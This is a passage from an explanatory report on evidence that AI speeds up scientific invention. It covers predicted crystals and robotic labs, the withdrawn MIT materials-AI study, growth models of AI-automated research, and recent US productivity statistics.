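where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000°C this comes to about 76 meV. Swapping two nearly identical elements, such as dysprosium and holmium, changes the energy by much less than that, so the predicted order is very unlikely to form. The laboratory would get a disordered compound instead, often one that chemists already know.

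Google DeepMind stood by its claims. In a talk for the company, Aykol (2024) reported more than 400,000 new stable materials and said that laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted crystals. He also described chemists who had used GNoME's energies to make new chlorides. These cases show that the calculations can identify real crystals and help people make them. The 736 are about 0.2 percent of the list, but this is not a success rate because nobody has tried to make most of the others. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, likewise compares several hundred compounds that have been made with millions that have been predicted.

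### Inside a robotic laboratory

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, run the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes predicted compounds. Its software starts with a target that a database lists as stable or nearly so. Language models trained on published papers then suggest ingredients and a temperature, according to *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026). Robots mix the powders, bake them and put the product in an X-ray machine. If the software finds too little of the target, it uses that result to choose another recipe.

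The X-ray step, called diffraction, identifies the product. X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers of atoms a distance d apart when they strike at an angle θ that satisfies

$$n\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

where n is a whole number. Each crystal therefore produces its own pattern of peaks, and software compares the measured pattern with the one calculated for the target. The difficulty is that an ordered crystal and its disordered relative can have nearly the same pattern, apart from a few weak peaks.

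*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab now works through experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. It still stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student then gets an alert, checks the cameras from home and tries to fix the problem. People also decide what to investigate, and they refine the machines. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

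A jam stops the work, but a robot that spills a little powder can carry on and produce a valid-looking result for a different mixture from the one intended. Most robotic laboratories can't detect and correct such errors as they happen, according to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026), which describes a vision system meant to help. Inorganic chemistry is especially hard to automate on a large scale because many materials need very high temperatures or several stages of processing.

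*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates three requirements for a robotic laboratory. The laboratory must run the intended experiment, gain information that improves the choice of the next one, and keep a record good enough to support its claim. A single score for the whole laboratory can't show which requirement it failed, since a spilled sample and a badly chosen experiment both lower the score. Xu and colleagues warn that engineers could raise such a score by running more experiments without improving the evidence.

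The time people spend checking also limits the gain from faster robots. Suppose a chemist needs four hours to make a sample and one hour to check its X-ray pattern. If robots make all the samples but the chemist still checks every pattern, the chemist can handle at most five times as many samples, however fast the robots are. The laboratory could rely on software for the checking, as the A-Lab did in its first major paper.

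### What the A-Lab made

In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that its robots had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. At 58 targets every 17 days, the laboratory would need about 300 years to make GNoME's 380,000 crystals, even if every attempt succeeded. Still, 41 new compounds in less than three weeks would have been remarkable for a single laboratory.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two-thirds were probably known disordered versions of the ordered targets. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the pattern better, or the robots had made the right compound but other chemists had reported it first. Leeman and colleagues admired the robots and recipes, and attributed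 the errors mainly to the automated X-ray analysis and to predictions that ignored disorder. They argued that chemists must try to explain the data with known compounds before claiming a new one.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analyzed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 of these, or 63 percent of the 57 targets, and found the other four inconclusive.

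The correction leaves open whether the robots made some of the targets, because the team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success and its critics do not. The critics have largely won the argument about novelty, since the team no longer claims that the compounds were new to science. The A-Lab did show that software and robots can find and carry out workable recipes for many compounds. This supports the technical part of the invention claim for making samples, but not for discovering materials.

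### Thirty-four predictions in a furnace

In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida reported a better test of the predictions in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, baked some of the samples for a week at 1,000°C and examined all of them with X-rays.

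Eight of the 34 formed the predicted structure or another ordered structure of the same composition, and chemists had already reported three of those eight. Ten others formed disordered versions of the target. In one of them, molybdenum and iridium should have taken separate places, which would have produced a peak at 23.6 degrees, but that peak was missing. Another 11 separated into several compounds. The remaining five formed a different disordered structure or products the team could not identify.

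The team found three new compounds by the strictest standard, which counts only ordered compounds at compositions nobody had reported. Three successes in 34 attempts is a rate of about 9 percent, though with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 24 percent. All three compounds contain platinum. One of them, TiPt₅Si, is about 93 percent platinum by weight, so it would need a very valuable use to become a product.

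Di Gianluca and colleagues also review earlier tests, whose results vary enormously:

| Targets | Attempted | Formed | What affects the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 | Ordered compounds at unreported compositions |
| Sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 | No known compounds of the same three elements |
| Another set of database predictions | 16 | 7 | Chemists had probably reported six before |
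| The A-Lab's targets, after correction | 57 | 36 | Includes partly disordered and known compounds |
| The Florida team's targets | 34 | 8 | Chemists had reported three before |

The best result came from a family in which chemists already had good intuition about what would be stable. This suggests that the choice of targets matters at least as much as the number of predictions.

The Florida team found that it would have chosen better by testing only targets with three properties. A separate AI model gave these targets a low probability of disorder, one database rated them as stable, and their atoms would vibrate around their places instead of drifting into a different structure. Eleven targets had all three properties, including all eight that formed. If making and checking a sample cost $500 (an invented figure), the three new compounds would have cost about $5,700 each without this filter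 and $1,800 each with it. The team derived the filter from the same 34 results, so it will probably work less well on other compounds.

The databases also conflict. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one, 14 are listed as stable in one and unstable in another. Publishing failed attempts could fix this in a way that adding millions more predictions will not, because each failure shows where a calculation went wrong.

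### The study that MIT disowned

None of these tests shows whether AI helps a company sell more products. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has disowned a paper that economists thought, for a few months, had answered that question. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released the paper in November 2024. It described an AI tool at a large, unnamed US company. The findings below are only the paper's claims.

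*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described 1,018 scientists in 221 teams. They could ask the tool for a material with certain properties, and it would suggest candidates to test. The company supposedly assigned the teams at random to three groups, which received the tool about six months apart, starting in May 2022. Comparing teams that had the tool with teams still waiting for it would then isolate its effect from other changes at the company.

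Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. He wrote that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, supposedly because the best were better at judging which suggestions to test. He also reported that 82 percent of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

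Economists had good reason to want such a study because random assignment would have removed the main doubt about the AlphaFold comparisons, that productive scientists may adopt AI first. The data also seemed to cover the path of ideas from the computer to a prototype, so they were relevant to both the technical and the economic parts of the invention claim. The drop from 44 to 17 percent looked like the effect of a bottleneck that slowed the gains without stopping them.

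The results also surprised two prominent MIT economists. Daron Acemoglu, who doubted that AI would do much for productivity, called the research "fantastic", and David Autor, who hoped that AI would reduce inequality, said he was "floored", according to Lahart's *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive* (2024). Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service both cited the paper.

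Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that the doubts began with Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on January 5, 2025. He thought the tool sounded too good for 2022, and he knew of only two US materials companies with enough scientists for such a study, 3M and Corning. Later that month, Corning filed a complaint about the web address corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. The two professors took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

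On May 16, 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT also asked for the paper's withdrawal but, citing student privacy, did not disclose what the review found. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. 3M and Corning deny running the experiment or sharing data with him. Dugan and Lahart also found an earlier draft with 421 teams instead of 221, and write that he appears to have invented the whole study.

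A materials scientist could have spotted other problems. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* points out that the paper used a single scale of novelty for substances as different as metals and polymers, without explaining how. Nearly every result was also clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a study of so many people and outcomes.

The preprint repository that hosted the paper has removed it, according to The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025). The Atlantic and Quanta Magazine, in *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), added warnings to their coverage. Acemoglu and Autor say nobody should rely on the findings. That includes the results about talent and job satisfaction as well as the headline figures. The withdrawal removes what had looked like the best evidence that AI helps materials scientists, but it does not show that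 AI fails to help them.

No randomized trial of similar scope seems to have replaced the study. The idea that expertise makes AI more useful has some separate support. *Bridging Distant Ideas* reviews studies of drug companies in which AI helped most where a company knew its field well enough to filter out false leads. Those studies concern a different industry, and a materials company can't use them to estimate how many more products to expect.

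### More papers on fewer topics

The best current evidence on working scientists covers their papers rather than products. *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarizes a study by Hao and colleagues (2026) of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.63 percent.

AI can increase each scientist's output while reducing the number of topics their field covers. Suppose ten scientists each publish one paper, all on different topics. With AI, each publishes three, but two of them now work on the same topic because it has the best data. Each scientist's output has tripled, while the group covers nine topics instead of ten. The choice may be sensible for each of them, since a topic with plenty of data is a good place to use AI.

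The figure of 3.02 probably overstates how much AI increases an individual scientist's output. If the scientists who adopted AI were already publishing twice as much as others, AI would account for an increase of only about 50 percent. The narrowing of topics is small by comparison, but it could matter a lot if the next useful method or material would have come from one of the neglected topics.

AlphaFold drew biologists toward less familiar proteins. A list of predicted crystals could do the same for chemists if it pointed them to unfamiliar compounds that they can make. But so far the predictions have been most reliable in families of compounds that chemists already understand, so a laboratory that wants a high success rate has a reason to keep working on those families.

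## Growth models and productivity statistics

If AI is speeding up useful research in enough fields, the whole economy should eventually produce more from the same labor and capital. Economists' calculations of how large this effect could be differ enormously, even between two 2026 papers co-written by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and Anthropic. In one, faster research adds less than 1 percent to US labor productivity by 2030. In the other, it can lead to growth that keeps accelerating.

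### Two models with an author in common

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, treat the US economy as a large collection of tasks. AI can do or help with cognitive tasks, such as management and office work, but not physical ones. The gain in total factor productivity is then roughly

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx s_L \, m \, d \, a$$

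where s_L is labor's share of income (0.6), m is the share of work that AI can affect, d is the fraction of that work people actually do with AI, and a is the gain each time, in logarithms. In the middle scenario for 2030, this comes to 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more because businesses also invest in more equipment.

| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
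|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth, per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

Nearly all of the extra growth comes from AI doing existing kinds of work more cheaply. The stock of ideas, which research adds to, accounts for only about 2% of the GDP gain in the extreme scenario.

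The contribution is this small because Korinek and colleagues give research a set share of GDP, about 4 percent by 2030, so AI increases research only as much as it increases GDP. In the last year of the extreme scenario, the larger research budget raises the growth rate of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent. Because ideas get harder to find, even sustaining the extra research forever would raise the stock of ideas by only about 10 percent, over decades.

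In effect, this assumes that researchers gain no more from AI than the average worker does. AI labs' experience suggests that research done on computers could gain much more. If AI multiplied all research effort by ten at the start of 2027, the stock of ideas would be about 32 percent above its normal path by 2030 under the same idea production function. But that would require AI to speed up laboratory work and clinical trials too, and the Anthropic Institute paper predicts that the physical tasks in research will remain slow.

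*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research.

Together, these loops can accelerate growth even when neither is strong enough to do so alone. For example, each 10 percent improvement in technology might raise the research effort needed for the next one by 10 percent. If better AI supplies 6 percent more effort and a richer economy pays for another 5 percent, effort rises by 11 percent and growth speeds up, whereas with only one loop growth would slow down.

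Davidson and colleagues run a simulation, based on recent AI progress, in which AI does all software research and automates just 5 percent of other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the equations must stop being accurate before then. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

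| Assumption | Anthropic Institute model | Explosive-growth model |
|---|---|---|
| Time span | Ends in 2030 | No fixed end; explosion within six years in the simulation |
| Physical tasks | No rapid advances in robotics | Bottlenecks matter less if automation keeps spreading |
| Research effort | Rises only as much as GDP | Rises directly as AI automates research |
| Effect of new ideas on automation | None | Can speed it up |

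The last assumption matters most. Korinek and colleagues set AI's capabilities for each year in advance, including any speed-up from AI improving itself. In their model, new ideas make people more productive but never automate anything. For this reason, they call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound".

The two results are therefore compatible. The 0.61 percent figure is weak evidence against the economic part of the invention claim, because the calculation leaves out the loop that the largest predicted gains depend on. The six-year figure is a poor forecast for today's economy, because it starts from fully automated software research, which no lab has achieved.

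### Weak links

Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute paper, and Christopher Tonetti have studied why automation might raise growth only slowly. They call the bottlenecks that limit growth "weak links".

How much weak links limit total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily the economy shifts toward tasks that have become cheaper. If AI makes a share s of tasks k times as cheap, and people and equipment can move freely to the other tasks, output per unit of input rises by a factor of

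$$\left[(1-s) + s\,k^{-(1-\sigma)}\right]^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5. That value gives these gains:

| How much cheaper AI makes its tasks | AI does 30% of tasks | AI does 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2× | 1.8× |
| 10 times | 1.6× | 6.8× |
| 100 times | 1.9× | 28× |
| Free | 2.0× | 100× |

When AI does 30 percent of tasks, making it another ten times better at them adds little, because the other 70 percent now account for most of the cost. Extending it to more kinds of work would help far more. The limit in the right-hand column is higher than the tenfold limit for a project in which a tenth of the work stays slow, because people can move from the tasks AI has taken over to the slow ones.

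If the economy could not substitute between tasks at all (σ = 0), the limits would fall to 1.4 and 10. If σ were 1 or higher, there would be no limit. The value of 0.5 originally comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and Jones and Tonetti assume a lower value. But published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, so economists cannot be sure that weak links would hold back growth indefinitely.

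Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, applies similar reasoning to individual research fields. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends mainly on what share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A materials laboratory where AI only predicts crystals may be close to the left-hand column of the table, while an AI lab could eventually reach the right-hand column.

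Capital could be a weak link too. In the extreme scenario, the US capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The model's capital stock starts at about 3.5 times annual GDP, so the country would have to add capital worth more than twice today's annual GDP in about three and a half years.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a larger supply of capital than historical saving rates would imply. They defend this on the grounds that data centers take only a year or two to build and attract money from all over the world. The need for so much capital is a serious reason to doubt that growth could exceed 10 percent by 2030, even if AI becomes capable enough, because the investment boom would have to be many times larger than today's.

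### AI research with a fixed number of chips

New chip factories take years to build, so the fastest AI self-improvement would have to come from better software on existing chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. The AI systems doing this work would also need chips for their experiments.

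*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labor can replace compute. If the replacement is easy, a lab with millions of AI researchers could keep making progress by choosing its experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. Otherwise, most of the new researchers would have to wait for chips.

Whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If it is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, an explosion requires returns to research so high that a fixed number of human researchers could have started one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider such high returns fairly implausible.

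They estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute was getting much cheaper relative to salaries. Their basic equation is

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and σ is 2.58, a lab uses about 380 times as much compute per person. If σ is zero, it uses no more than before.

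The basic equation gave the estimate of 2.58. But the leading models were growing, so an experiment at a realistic scale needed far more compute in 2024 than in 2014. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this by counting experiments near the scale of the leading models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two results have opposite implications. Random error does not explain the difference, because the margins of error, about 1.3 and 0.8, leave the first estimate above 1 and the second below it.

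The data are also poor. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption holds constant the number of frontier-scale experiments a lab could run, although the second equation is supposed to measure how labs changed that number. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

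Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones. If AI got much better at this, a lab could run many more useful experiments on the same chips. Among other things, Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how they divide their spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, which could help settle the matter.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) studies the supply of AI researchers and leaves out compute for experiments. Growth models usually assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do,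 from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

Automating more tasks and making AI more efficient can each raise research output only up to a limit without the other. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, if AI can do only half of the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labor multiplies research output by at most 5.9. If AI learns every task but becomes no more efficient, a lab with 1,000 people and chips that do the work of another 1,000 will never produce more than 2,000 people could.

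Tadepalli calculates separate returns on efficiency and capability. The return on efficiency is the number of times the supply of AI labor doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The return on capability is the same figure for the limit set by the tasks that still need people. Both returns have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

He estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate relies on METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

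The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling of cumulative research would eventually make progress about 5 percent faster at 1.07, but about a third slower at 0.45.

A self-sustaining acceleration happens in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. It happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction loss, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the rate for frontier models could be quite different.

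The 49 percent figure also assumes that compute for training and experiments does not hold up progress. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, the chance of an acceleration from software alone is much smaller.

Better chips, and more of them, could make up for this. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that the software loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at roughly 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The two chip loops have better odds but are slower, because they depend on manufacturing. So AI progress may well accelerate over many years even if it does not explode within months.

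Ord (2026) points to another limit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the time each trip around the loop takes. If a lab takes 12 months to build its next model, and each later model takes half as long as the one before, it could build infinitely many models in 24 months. But if no model can take less than a month, the lab builds four models in the first 22.5 months and then one a month.

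Progress could still be extraordinarily fast, especially if each improvement is larger than the last. But it could not become infinite at a particular date, unlike in the explosive-growth simulation. Ord shows that reaching infinity would require the time per loop to fall rapidly toward zero, which long training runs make difficult.

### What the productivity statistics show

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to the 2017 to 2024 average of 2.0 percent a year.

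The figure does little to show which of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios is closest to the truth, because all three start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Forecasters who expect 2030 growth of 2.4 percent or 15 percent should all have predicted roughly the statistics we have.

Some economists think AI's effect is already visible. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) estimates that software products and software research contributed half of US labor productivity growth from 2017 to 2024. The growth rate was 1.2 percentage points higher in that period than in 2012–2017, and the paper attributes half of the increase to software.

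A longer draft with the same title, by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), explains the calculation. Software's contribution has two parts:

- The software industries became more productive. Multiplying their productivity growth by their share of the economy, about 6 percent, gives 0.37 percentage points a year.
- Businesses of all kinds used more software per hour of work, which added 0.67 percentage points a year.

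The total of about 1 percentage point a year is large, but the draft treats all software capital as a reflection of AI, including payroll programs and ordinary websites. The industry data also include newspaper publishing, because the government groups it with software publishing. Most of the period came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, although businesses were already using other kinds of AI. If AI accounted for a tenth of software's contribution, it added about 0.1 percentage points a year.

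Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed to link the acceleration to particular advances in AI. They expect AI to add as much as 1 percentage point a year to US productivity growth in the long run, and about 0.3 points in Europe. Despite the paper's title, they do not consider how AI could transform science, so their estimates cover only part of the invention claim.

In their 2026 review, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues examine the properties of generative AI rather than its measured effect. They find, as in the Brookings working paper, that it resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but here they call the evidence only "suggestive". They take this evidence as a sign of faster productivity growth to come but are uncertain about the size of the effect.

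AI keeps improving, and the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. The evidence on adoption is more mixed. In a March 2026 Census Bureau survey, about 17 percent of US firms used AI, while McKinsey had reported 88 percent in November 2025. The Census Bureau's representative sample consists mostly of small firms, whereas McKinsey's respondents come largely from big companies. In a Gallup poll, half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily. If a technology must be used widely and often to affect national output, AI is still far from that level of use.

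### Why research gains would appear late and partly unmeasured

Even a very successful technology adds little to national productivity while its industry is small. Between 1760 and 1800, steam technology improved by about 3 percent a year, but the industry's weight in the economy was only 0.2 percent. Bontadini and colleagues put steam's total contribution to annual productivity growth in that period at 0.01 percentage points. The contribution reached 0.29 points only between 1830 and 1860, when railways were spreading. Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to have an effect sooner, because software is already a much larger part of the economy than steam was.

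Research is a small part of the economy, at about 3.5 percent of US GDP. A tool that made every researcher 10 percent more productive would at first add research worth about 0.35 percent of GDP, even if statisticians counted the extra discoveries at full value.

National accounts usually cannot show whether AI has made research more productive, because they value much research by its cost. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research and finds one useful battery material. With AI, it spends the same amount and finds three. The accounts record $100 million of research both times. The two extra materials affect measured productivity only when someone uses them to make better or cheaper batteries. The same method can also overstate AI's contribution, since a company that spends twice as much on research agents and discovers nothing still adds to recorded investment.

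For new drugs and materials the wait can be long, and during that time the economy bears the costs of testing without the benefits.

Some benefits will never appear in output per hour. AlphaFold's predictions are free, and a proof about fluid flow has no market price. A medicine that gives retired people several more healthy years could be very valuable without making any worker more productive. Korinek and colleagues also leave out the value of using AI at home, which mostly falls outside GDP.

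Because of these delays, ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is weak evidence against the invention claim. But its supporters cannot cite the delays indefinitely, because research gains have to produce things people can count, such as successful phase II trials and factories making new materials, before they reach the national statistics. If AI is making research several times as productive, those counts should rise years before GDP does.

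### Forecasts

Published forecasts of AI's effect on labor productivity growth over the next decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, output per hour would be about 1 percent higher than without AI at the low end and 41 percent higher at the high end.

Much of this range comes from different guesses about how AI will affect ordinary work. A study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for example, assumes roughly that AI can affect 30 percent of tasks, that businesses will profitably automate 20 percent of those, and that each automated task will cost 30 percent less. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of 1.8 percent over ten years, or 0.18 percentage points a year. If businesses automated 60 percent of the affected tasks instead, the gain would triple without AI becoming any more inventive.

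The forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is far above this range. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it likely that AI will produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. If technology normally raises total factor productivity by 1 percent a year, that pace would raise it by at least 10 percent a year, provided businesses could use the discoveries as fast as AI made them. The slow steps in medicine and materials make such rapid use unlikely for many products.

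Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and used the median answers as inputs to their model. The result was close to the substantial-change scenario, with GDP about 8 percent higher in 2030 than without AI. But respondents were divided. 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

They disagreed even more about invention. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 percent thought it never would. These answers hardly affect the GDP forecast, because the calculation treats a Nobel-level discovery as one of eight tasks that AI might learn to do and gives it no more weight than writing routine business emails.
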